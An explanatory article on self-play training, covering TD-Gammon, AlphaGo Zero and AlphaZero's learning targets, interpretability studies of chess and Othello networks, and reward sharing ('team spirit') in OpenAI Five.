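# Self-play in which one policy plays both sides of a zero-sum game

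## What does it mean for one network to play both sides?

Self-play trains a program on games it plays against itself. A single neural network chooses the moves for both opponents, the rules of the game determine who won, and a training procedure adjusts the network according to the result. Programs trained this way play backgammon about as well as the best humans, and Go and chess better than any human. More recently, researchers have used self-play on language models, more to improve their reasoning than to make them good at games.

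Papers use the term "self-play" differently. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any training in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) calls it "naive self-play" when every player runs the latest version of the policy, so that changing one player changes them all at once. Here, "self-play" means this narrower case, and a "frozen opponent" is an earlier or separate network that plays but does not learn from the game.

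### Learning from reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given a description of a chess position, it computes an output, and changing the weights changes that output. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the player observes, so a network that outputs these probabilities is a policy. A player observes the whole board in Go, but only their own cards and the betting so far in poker.

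Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by trial and error. The program acts, and from time to time it receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) explains that the reward often comes only after a long series of actions, so the learner must divide the credit or blame among them. The total reward over one play of the game is called the return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the general definition, in which later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. Most board games give a reward only at the end, typically 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so the return is the final reward.

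One common way to use the return is the policy gradient. The policy plays a batch of games. For each game, the procedure computes the small change to the weights that would make the actions taken more probable, then multiplies that change by the return. The weights therefore move in that direction after a win and in the opposite direction after a loss. The procedure doesn't identify which moves were good, so a blunder in a game the player won also becomes more probable. It takes many games for moves that tend to precede wins to become more probable than those that tend to precede losses.

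Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*, a system for training language models on machine-written games, use the standard rule. Each player's record of each game proposes a change to the weights, and the procedure averages these changes over the batch:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; (R - b)\,\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here θ is the weights and π is the policy. At its turn t, the player observes o and takes action a, and R is its return from the whole game. The sum over turns gives the direction to move the weights to make that player's actions more probable. The baseline b is an expected return, subtracted from R so that the update reflects whether the player did better or worse than expected. For example, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a first player who wins 70% of games and loses the rest has an expected return of 0.4, so a win counts as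 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. A baseline that does not depend on the player's actions makes the update less noisy without changing its average.

### When one side's gain is the other's loss

In a game, the result also depends on someone else's choices. Here, a seat means a position in a game with its own observations and reward, such as White or Black in chess. A game is zero-sum if the rewards of the opposing sides always add up to zero. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual small example. In the table, the first number in each cell is the reward of the player choosing the row, and the second is the reward of the player choosing the column.

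| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

This game is also symmetric. Both seats have the same options and payoffs, so swapping the players only swaps their rewards. Chess with fixed colours is not quite symmetric because White moves first, and Li and colleagues note that most games favour the first mover. Assigning colours at random makes the game symmetric until the colours are assigned.

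A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper, which wins every time. Paper is also the best response to someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. It wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average score of 0.25 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as -1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium has both players choosing each option with probability one third. Neither player can always choose the same option in equilibrium, because every option loses to another.

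Exploitability measures how safe a policy is. The value of a two-player zero-sum game is the expected reward that a player can secure even against the best opponent, and it is zero if the game is symmetric. A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can win against it beyond that value. (Murphy averages this over the two seats, which makes no difference if the game is symmetric and both seats use the same policy.) Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the half-rock policy has 0.25, and the equilibrium policy has 0.

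When always-rock plays itself, it draws every game. The half-rock and equilibrium policies each win against themselves as often as they lose. All three policies average zero even though they differ in quality, so a policy's average score against itself doesn't show how good it is.

### One set of weights and two players

Saying that a program "played itself and won" conflates the weights, the copies and the seat reward. The weights are the numbers that training changes, and self-play uses one set of them. A copy is a running instance of the network acting from one seat, so a two-player game has two copies. They count as two because each works from the observations of its own seat, whether they run on different machines or one machine calls the same network on alternate turns. The seat reward is the number that the game assigns to one seat in one play. If White wins, the record of White's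 moves carries a 1 and the record of Black's moves carries a −1. The weights neither won nor lost, because they occupied both seats.

Copies with the same weights can act quite differently. Kuhn poker, for example, uses a deck of three cards, a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in a chip and receives one card, which the other cannot see, and there is a single round of betting. A sensible policy facing a bet calls with the king, which cannot lose, and folds with the jack, which cannot win. If this policy plays both seats, one copy may bet while the other folds, because they hold different cards. Sharing weights does not let either copy see the other's card.

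In chess both players see the whole board, so the difference has to come from something else. Murphy describes a common method that represents the position as two lists, the player's own pieces and then the opponent's, and swaps the lists when it is the other side's turn. The network then always receives the position from the point of view of the player about to move, so one policy can play both White and Black.

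Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, instead used a network that estimated the chances of four outcomes: an ordinary win for White, a double-stakes win for White, and the same two for Black. On each turn the program scored every legal move and chose the one with the best expected outcome for the side making it. It therefore used the same estimates to play for White or for Black, depending on whose turn it was.

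Two copies of a policy can choose different actions even when given identical inputs, because the policy outputs probabilities and each copy samples its action independently. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two copies of the equilibrium policy choose different moves two-thirds of the time.

### From checkers to language models

The idea is nearly as old as machine learning. In 1959 Arthur Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described an IBM 704 program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the balance of pieces. The program could play both sides of a game, which Samuel found especially useful early in learning. But after some "relatively unsuccessful attempts" to have it revise its own scoring formula with one player on both sides, he split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha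 adjusted its formula after every move, while Beta kept the same one for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three or so of these the program drastically changed Alpha's formula, on the assumption that it was on the wrong track. Hernandez and colleagues trace naive self-play to Samuel and describe both of his players as updating a shared evaluation at the same time, but in the Alpha and Beta procedure Samuel reports, only Alpha's formula changed during a game.

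TD-Gammon, which Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, is a cleaner case. One network chose the moves for both sides from the first game. Its weights were random at the start, so it played randomly, and early games often lasted several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with about 50 to 60 in human games. After each move, the training procedure shifted the network's earlier estimates towards its newest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. After 200,000 games with only the raw board as input, the network roughly equalled Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on recorded expert games. Adding hand-designed features made it much stronger. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

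Two decades later, AlphaGo beat the world champion at Go after learning from both expert moves and self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without the expert moves. More recently, researchers have applied self-play to language models. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) lists several such projects, including SPIRAL, which trains a model on zero-sum games played in text, and MARSHAL, whose games include tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. These games are attractive because their rules determine who won, so nobody has to grade the model's answers. Researchers also hope that skill at the games carries over to other reasoning, and Li and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. They first trained a small model to imitate a larger one's self-play, which raised its average score on 13 reasoning benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Training the small model through its own self-play then raised the score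 to 64.9, so most of the improvement came from imitation.

### A win and a loss from the same game

TD-Gammon's network learned to predict who would win, and a game has the same result whichever side one views it from, so the oddity of one network playing both sides is easy to miss. It is clearer when training updates the policy directly, as in the formula above. Suppose White wins a game of chess. White's record carries a 1, so the update makes White's moves more probable in the positions where White made them. Black's record carries a −1, so the update makes Black's moves less probable. Both changes are made to the same weights.

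Reinforcement learning changes a policy's weights to increase its expected return. When one policy plays both sides of a zero-sum game, the two sides' returns sum to zero for every policy, so training cannot increase their total. Li and colleagues give this as their reason for defining the objective separately for each side. Their procedure treats each side in turn as the learner, holds the opponent's moves fixed as if they were part of the environment, and adds the two updates together.

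This procedure is well defined and a computer can follow it easily, but its purpose is harder to state. The winning and losing copies are the same network, so neither is better than the other, and an update that rewards one changes both. Since training gives one set of weights both a win and a loss from the same game, it is unclear which side's success the network is learning.

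## How do AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from both the winner and the loser?

AlphaGo Zero, which the AI laboratory DeepMind described in 2017, largely avoids this problem because it does not use the policy gradient. Its network learns to predict who will win from a given position and to imitate the moves that a search recommends in that position. It can learn both tasks from the winner's positions and the loser's. Its successor, AlphaZero, uses nearly the same procedure for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

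### What goes into the network and what comes out

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a network with weights θ that takes a position s and computes two outputs:

$$(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy p is a list of probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value v is a forecast of the result for the player about to move, given as a single number from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

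The network receives the position as 17 board-sized grids, called planes. Eight planes mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, and another eight do the same for the opponent's stones. The network needs this history because the rules of Go forbid repeating a position. The two sets swap whenever the turn changes, like the two lists of pieces in the chess method that Murphy describes.

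The last plane gives the colour to move, with a 1 at every point for Black and a 0 for White. The network needs it because of komi, the points White receives for moving second, which were 7.5 in DeepMind's evaluation matches. Suppose the game is over and the current player is 5 points ahead on the board. After komi, that player wins by 12.5 points if they are White but loses by 2.5 if they are Black, and the other 16 planes are the same in both cases. Apart from komi, the rules treat the colours alike, so Silver and colleagues could show the network every position from the point of view of the player about to move.

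### Searching on behalf of whoever moves next

AlphaGo Zero does not simply play the move to which p gives the highest probability. Before each move in training it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At each step along the way it takes the move a with the highest value of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

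$$U(s,a) = c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

N counts how often earlier simulations tried a move, P is the probability the network gave it, and c is a constant. Q is the average value of the positions those simulations reached through the move. A move with a high P that the search has rarely tried has a large U, so the search tries it. As visits to the move accumulate, U shrinks and the choice depends increasingly on Q.

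When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds the resulting v to the averages of all the moves that led there. The players alternate moves, but v forecasts the result for only the player to move in the new position, so the program has to change its sign at every ply (a single move by one side). Suppose Black makes a move, White replies, and the network gives the new position a v of 0.6. Black is to move, so this value is good for Black. The program therefore adds −0.6 to the average for White's reply and +0.6 to the average for Black's earlier move. The backup formula in the AlphaGo Zero paper adds v without showing the change of sign, but davidADSP (2019), a programmer who posted code for a search of this kind, includes it. That code adds the value at positions where the player to move is the same as in the new position and subtracts it at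 the others.

The search uses the same rule for both players, always taking the move with the highest total. White's averages are Black's with the sign reversed, so the simulated White looks for positions that are bad for Black. Without the sign change, the simulated White would choose moves that help Black win. Silver and colleagues remark that the search is itself a kind of self-play within a single turn.

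The program then turns the visit counts into new probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, these are proportional to the counts, so a move that received 1,200 of 1,600 visits has a probability of 0.75. After that, the program always plays the most visited move. The program also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so it sometimes examines moves it would otherwise ignore.

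The search makes the program far stronger. In DeepMind's internal tournament, the final network playing its most probable move without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program had 5,185. A gap of 200 points means the stronger player wins about 75% of the time. The search probabilities are therefore worth imitating, even though the same network guided the search that produced them.

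### From one result to many targets

When a game ends, the program scores it to get a final reward of 1 or −1. For each position in the game, it then stores the position s, the search probabilities π and the outcome z. The outcome is the final reward from the perspective of the player about to move, so z is +1 in positions where the winner was about to move and −1 in positions where the loser was.

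The same bookkeeping works for tic-tac-toe, which is short enough to follow in full. Number the squares 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom. X takes the centre (5) and O the top middle (2). X takes the top left corner (1), and O must block the diagonal at 9. X then plays 4, which threatens to complete both the left column and the middle row. O can block only one of them, at 6, and X wins at 7. These are the records for the first three positions:

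| Position | To move | Own marks | Opponent's marks | Move played | Outcome z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | none | none | 5 | +1 |
| 2 | O | none | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | X | 5 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The signs alternate, but the −1 in position 2 and the +1 in position 3 both mean that X won. They belong to different inputs, so the network can fit both at once. If it gives position 2 a value of −0.8 and position 3 a value of 0.8, its squared error is 0.04 in each. The network can improve its forecasts for the losing seat without worsening those for the winning seat, so the two seats' training errors, unlike their rewards, do not cancel.

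A label can still be misleading. In position 2, taking a corner would have led to a draw with good play, but O played 2 and lost, so the position is labelled −1. In other games O will take the corner and draw, and the same position will be labelled 0. (Go with a komi of 7.5 has no draws.) Minimising the squared error moves v towards the average of these labels. The value therefore estimates how the program's own games turn out, and it approaches the result of perfect play only as the program's play improves.

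Training adjusts the weights to reduce the following loss, a number that is smaller when the network fits its targets better:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search probabilities π. The last keeps the weights small, so that the network does not merely memorise its training games. (The c here is not the constant in the search formula.)

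The outcome z appears only in the first term of the loss function. After a lost game, the policy gradient makes the loser's moves less probable, but AlphaGo Zero's loss function moves p towards the search's move probabilities in both players' positions alike. If the search gave most of its visits to square 2 in the second position above, the network learns from this game to play 2 there, even though O lost.

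The defeat affects O's play less directly. The +1 in position 3 raises the network's value for that position, in which X is to move. The next time the program searches from position 2, a simulation that tries square 2 reaches position 3, and the program reverses the sign of the higher value because the choice is O's. Square 2 now has a lower value for O, so the search visits it less often. π therefore gives it a lower probability, and after training so does p. Because one network evaluates positions for both players, the result recorded for the winner also improves the loser's play.

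### The 55% gate

Silver and colleagues trained their first AlphaGo Zero for about three days on 4.9 million games against itself. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had first been trained on human games.

This training used two versions of the network at a time. One was the best version so far, which played both sides of the self-play games. The other was a newer version, which the training procedure updated on positions drawn from the latest 500,000 of those games. Every 1,000 updates, the program saved a copy of the newer version and had it play 400 games against the best one. The copy replaced the best version only if it won more than 55% of these games.

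The margin was meant to avoid promoting a network that had won by luck. Two equally strong players would each win 200 of the 400 games on average, with a standard deviation of 10, so a new network no better than the old one would exceed 220 wins only about once in fifty attempts. These matches are the only part of the procedure in which one network can beat another.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which has no gate. It keeps a single network, updates it continually, and generates games with the latest weights whether or not they are stronger than the previous ones. To allow for draws, it estimates the expected outcome instead of the probability of winning, so z can be −1, 0 or 1. The chess network receives 119 planes. For the current position and each of the seven before it,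 six planes show the current player's pieces, one for each type, six show the opponent's, and two count repetitions. Seven more planes give the colour to move, castling rights and move counts. The program turns the board to face the player about to move.

AlphaZero became very strong without the gate, AlphaGo Zero's test of each new network against the last. In chess it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, then a leading conventional engine, and in Go it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. The Go result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the gate, because AlphaZero also stopped using the rotations and reflections of the board that had given AlphaGo Zero extra training examples.

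### Does the network have a "mine" and a "theirs"?

AlphaZero's input has separate planes for the current player's pieces and the opponent's, so it would be unsurprising to find that the trained network also represents them separately. Studying what the network computes from them is more informative.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained the chess network for a million steps and examined it during training. Their main tool was the linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside one layer of the network. They fitted each probe to predict a chess concept, such as whether a player has both bishops. If the probe also predicts the concept in positions it was not fitted on, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form. For most concepts, they fitted probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games. They took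 many of the concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8 and wrote another 116 themselves.

Their result for material, the pieces each side has left, is the most relevant to "mine" and "theirs". A probe could read either player's piece count from every layer and at every stage of training, because the programmers had supplied each player's pieces separately in the input. The difference between the two counts became readable only after training, and more so in the deeper layers, so the network learned that comparison in training.

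McGrath and colleagues predicted v, AlphaZero's forecast of a chess game's result, from the current player's surplus or deficit of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights for these five pieces in their prediction had settled close to the values that chess players conventionally give them. When the researchers used broader concepts instead, material began to matter to the prediction at around 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

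Another probe predicted whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move. Its accuracy rose from layer to layer, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network considers the opponent's possible moves as well as the player's own, looking at least one move ahead without help from the search. The probe for Stockfish's overall score reached an r² above 0.75 after ten layers (1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average).

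McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes measure correlation, so a probe may detect something that usually accompanies a concept instead of the concept itself, and the network may not use what the probe detects. Even a perfect probe would leave questions about goals hard to answer, because the value v is only a forecast of who will win. A program could use the same forecast to lose on purpose by always choosing the move with the best forecast for its opponent. AlphaZero plays to win because its search chooses moves with high values for the player making them, and p then learns to copy that search.

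In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that do not appear in human games and had four of the world's top grandmasters study examples of them. They list motivation as one of the differences between the grandmasters and AlphaZero, which they describe as trained to evaluate positions accurately, assuming optimal play.

### Looking ahead in Leela Chess Zero

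To find out whether a network uses the information it contains, researchers have to change that information and see how the output changes. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program built on AlphaZero's design. They removed the search and studied only the policy network, which has 15 layers and about 109 million weights. The network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the numbers for one square at a time.

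From 900,000 chess puzzles, the study kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one of these, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela finds the knight move by looking ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice, even though no piece moves there until White's next turn.

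Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for instance with one piece moved. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. When they did this in the tenth layer for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged only 0.55.

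Two further experiments support this. In the twelfth layer, one component often carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Jenner and colleagues set the number that controls this transfer, one of about 1.5 million of its kind, to zero, and the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. They also trained a probe to predict the destination of the later move. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights.

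The square to which the opponent would move did not have a comparable effect, and Jenner and colleagues are unsure why. They suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, or that the first move may look just as good when the opponent's best reply is removed from the calculation. Either way, the evidence for planning in these positions concerns the moves of the player whose turn it is.

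The experiment doesn't show that self-play gave the network a side to plan for. Leela's programmers label the pieces "player" and "opponent" and turn the board to face the player, so the point of view is again built in. The version that Jenner and colleagues used learned to imitate an earlier network's searches rather than training on its own games, and a network can look ahead to imitate a search accurately. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives. They chose positions in which looking ahead was likely to help, so the results don't show how often Leela does so in ordinary play.

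*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) returns to the question and examines the same version of Leela. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) states in its subtitle that learned priors override look-ahead in a chess-playing network. A prior here is the network's preference for certain moves before any calculation. If these preferences can override look-ahead, then finding a plan inside a network is not enough to predict its move.

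### Othello-GPT, which never tried to win

The studies of AlphaZero and Leela share a weakness, which is that the programmers supplied the point of view as part of the input. Othello-GPT, a language model described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), has no such input. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move from written records of games of Othello. The records listed only the moves, without showing the board or which player owned each disc. Li and colleagues nevertheless found a representation of the board inside the model, and it influenced the model's predictions.

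Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the model labels each square of that board as "mine", "yours" or empty relative to the current player, rather than labelling discs as black or white. When the researchers changed these labels by adding and subtracting vectors, the model's predictions changed accordingly, which showed that the model was using them.

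The rules of Othello suggest a reason. A player must place a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs then change colour. This takes a separate rule for each player if the discs are called black and white, but only one rule if they are called "mine" and "yours". A model that predicts both players' moves can therefore use the same computation on every turn if it relabels the discs after each move.

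Later work supports the finding that such models represent the board, but suggests that not all of them use that representation to choose moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello moves and recovered the layout of the board from all of them, with up to 99% accuracy. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) tested smaller models. A single-layer model made legal moves about 95% of the time, and a probe could read the board from it. Altering that board information changed the choice of moves in a four-layer model but not in the single-layer one.

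Othello-GPT learned to continue game records, including the moves of players who went on to lose, without an opponent or a reward for winning. It still came to divide the board into "mine" and "yours", so a network can make this distinction without having learned to favour either side. The discs that are "mine" on one turn are "yours" on the next, just as Black's stones move from one set of AlphaGo Zero's input planes to the other.

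## How is reward divided when copies are both teammates and opponents?

In chess and Go, a copy of the network meets only one other copy, its opponent. The AI company OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2, and in most of its training games, ten copies of one network played in two teams of five. OpenAI's researchers therefore had to decide how much each copy's reward should depend on the success of its teammates and opponents.

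### Ten heroes and one network

Two teams of five play Dota 2 on a square map with their bases in opposite corners. Each player controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the other team's base. Heroes grow stronger as they earn gold and experience, for instance by killing creeps, the small computer-controlled units that march towards the enemy base. A game takes about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action for each hero 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times per game.

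The final network in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) had about 159 million weights. Most of them belong to a layer called an LSTM, which gives the network a memory by carrying information from one moment to the next. A separate replica of the network controls each hero. The replicas have identical weights, but each has its own memory.

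Teammates in Dota 2 share their view of the map, so the five replicas on a team receive nearly the same 16,000 numbers. An extra input identifies the hero each replica controls, so that the replicas can act differently. A few other inputs differ, such as the distance from that hero to each unit. The replicas on the other team see different parts of the map, and the input that marks a hero as a teammate or an enemy has the opposite value for them.

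In the early version that OpenAI (2018) announced, the heroes had no explicit way to communicate. The final network linked teammates in a limited way. Each replica summarised its observation as a list of numbers, and for each number in the first quarter of the list, it received the highest value that any of the five replicas had computed. A replica could therefore respond to something that only a teammate had in its input, although their memories stayed separate.

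### From thousands of games to one update

OpenAI Five's training games ran on rollout machines with between 80,000 and 172,800 processors in total. These machines sent each observation to a pool of graphics chips (GPUs), which ran the network and returned the actions. After every 256 timesteps, about 34 seconds of play, each rollout machine sent its latest record to another group of GPUs, the optimizers, which computed the changes to the weights.

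Each optimizer kept a store of recent records, drew 120 short stretches of play from it at random, and calculated an update. The system averaged the updates from all the optimizers and applied the result to the single set of weights. After 32 of these steps, it published a new version of the weights, which the GPUs playing the games then fetched.

At the peak, with 1,536 optimizers, each update to the weights used almost 3 million timesteps. Each timestep contained the actions of five heroes, so nearly 15 million actions, from many games at different stages, contributed to one update. Gershgorn's (2018) news report on the project, *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*, describes the bots as learning from the successes and failures of both sides.

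The optimizers usually received a record of play long before the game ended, so the network had a second output that predicted each hero's future reward. The training algorithm, a policy gradient method called proximal policy optimization, used this prediction as its baseline and limited how far one update could shift the action probabilities.

The weights also changed during games. The rollout machines ran Dota 2 at about half its normal speed, so a 45-minute game took an hour and a half, and they switched to new weights about once a minute. In the final system, a copy therefore kept its hero and memory for the whole game but went through dozens of versions of the weights. Berner and colleagues had at first let each game finish on one version, but the records could be thousands of steps out of date when they arrived, and the resulting updates were "often useless or destructive". Even a delay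 of about eight versions, which took only minutes, slowed learning considerably.

### What each hero earns

Winning is what matters in the end, but one result says little about which of 20,000 actions were good. Berner and colleagues therefore also rewarded events that human players generally consider good or bad. The main rewards give an idea of the scale:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
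| Winning the game | 5 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | every hero on the team |
| Destroying a first-tier tower | 2.25 | every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | the hero who gains it |
| Dying | −1 | the hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | the hero who makes the kill |
| Landing the last hit on a creep | −0.16 | the hero who lands it |

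Kills and last hits carry penalties, but both also bring gold and experience, which are rewarded separately. With those rewards included, a last hit is worth about 0.4.

The first of three adjustments multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. Heroes are stronger late in the game and earn far more reward then, so without this correction training would concentrate on the late game.

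The second adjustment subtracts the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. The contest to destroy the ancient is already zero-sum, but gold is not, because both teams can collect it from creeps at the same time. OpenAI says the subtraction is meant to prevent the agents from "finding positive-sum situations". Without it, a single network playing both sides could raise its total reward by having both teams gather gold without fighting. After the subtraction, equal gains on the two sides cancel, and the rewards of all ten heroes always add to zero.

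The third adjustment, which OpenAI called "team spirit", divides rewards among teammates. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the average for its team is ρ̄, its reward becomes

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}$$

The team spirit τ is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 each hero keeps what it earned, and at 1 all five receive the team's average. The order of the last two adjustments makes no difference to the result, which is

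$$\text{credit}_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}_{\text{team}} - \bar{\rho}_{\text{enemy}}$$

Suppose one hero earns 0.4, roughly the value of a last hit, and nobody else earns anything. The team's average is 0.08. With τ at 0.3, the hero's credit is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.304. Each teammate gets 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.024, and each enemy gets −0.08. The same calculation for other values of τ gives:

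| Team spirit τ | Hero who earned 0.4 | Each of 4 teammates | Each of 5 enemies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.304 | 0.024 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.144 | 0.064 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

The team's total is 0.4 in every row and the enemies' is −0.4, so τ only redistributes credit within a team, but it still changes which actions benefit a hero. Suppose a hero can sacrifice itself, losing 1, so that a teammate gains g. The sacrifice raises the hero's own credit only if g is greater than 1 + 5(1 − τ)/τ. When τ is 0, no individual gain by a teammate is enough. The teammate must gain more than 12.7 when τ is 0.3, more than 2.25 when it is 0.8, and more than 1 when it is 1.

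Rewards for winning and for destroying buildings go to the whole team whatever the team spirit (τ) is, so even at τ = 0 a hero gains from dying if its death lets the team destroy a barracks. Berner and colleagues' description of this setting as "every hero for themselves" is therefore slightly too strong. If winning were the only reward, all five heroes would always earn the same and τ would have no effect. Berner and colleagues tried rewarding only the final result in a small-scale experiment. The policy learned to beat a bot with hand-written rules consistently, but needed far more games than with the full set of rewards.

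### Why team spirit started low

The researchers wanted to end with τ at 1 because the goal was for the team to win. They started lower because a shared reward makes it harder to tell which hero's action caused it. Suppose, as a simplification that ignores the enemies, that a hero's action affects only its own earnings and that the five heroes' earnings otherwise vary independently and to the same degree. At τ = 1, the hero's reward then includes a fifth of the effect of its action and a fifth of each teammate's unrelated earnings. Compared with τ = 0, detecting the effect takes five times as much data at τ = 1, but only about 2.5% more at τ = 0.3.

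When an action mainly helps a teammate, a low τ gives a clear signal but rewards the wrong thing. Gershgorn reports that bots trained to do well individually learned to steal kills from each other. Brooke Chan, an OpenAI engineer, told him that with more team spirit (a higher τ), the bots put more effort into team fights and saving one another. Neither account includes measurements, but both are consistent with the reward arithmetic.

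OpenAI's early version raised τ from 0 to 1 during training. In the main run, from June 2018 to April 2019, τ rose from 0.3 to 1. Berner and colleagues later trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch. They kept τ at 0.3 for the first 13 days, then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. They had planned to raise it to 1, but Rerun caught up with OpenAI Five first. Rerun eventually won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. But it had used the final versions of the game and the network design from its first day, while OpenAI Five had been through ten months of alterations, so this result doesn't show that 0.8 is a better setting than 1.

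A smaller experiment by Berner and colleagues compares values of team spirit, τ, more directly. They trained a network at each value for about a week, using batches an eighth the size of Rerun's, and recorded how soon it reached various levels of skill. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based here on wins against a fixed set of opponents, so the test was the same however a network's rewards were divided. Random play rates 0 and the hand-scripted bot about 105. A gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of the time.

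Below a rating of 125, the network with τ at 0 learned fastest. At 150 and 175, the one with τ at 0.5 was ahead. This supports starting with a low τ and then raising it, but the evidence covers only ratings well below that of the finished system, which was above 250. Berner and colleagues hypothesize that a τ of 1 is best later in training. They could not repeat every run, although four runs with identical settings differed by only about 2 points.

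An accident in Rerun may be further evidence. Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and any hero on either team can pick it up. When Rerun's heroes began to use it, their skill declined, and it rose again when the researchers banned the item. The original run had coped with the item, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because τ had already reached 1 when they added it in November 2018. A rapier that changes hands can cause large swings in individual heroes' rewards, which make future rewards hard to predict, but swings between teammates cancel out when reward is fully shared.

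Recent work with language models has used full reward sharing from the start. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small model, with no assigned roles, to exchange messages while working on a problem. In one task, each copy held a private number, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted the complete sorted list. Every copy received the same reward, with a deduction for the amount of text the team produced. When each copy was instead rewarded only for its own success, the copies cooperated less. Jha and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Sending a number uses up text and helps the other copies, but the sender benefits only from what it receives.

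Jha and colleagues use a shared reward that depends on the team's best outcome, whereas OpenAI Five's reward with τ at 1 is the average over the team's members. In their view, an average would give each copy a reason to solve the problem separately and then argue for its answer.

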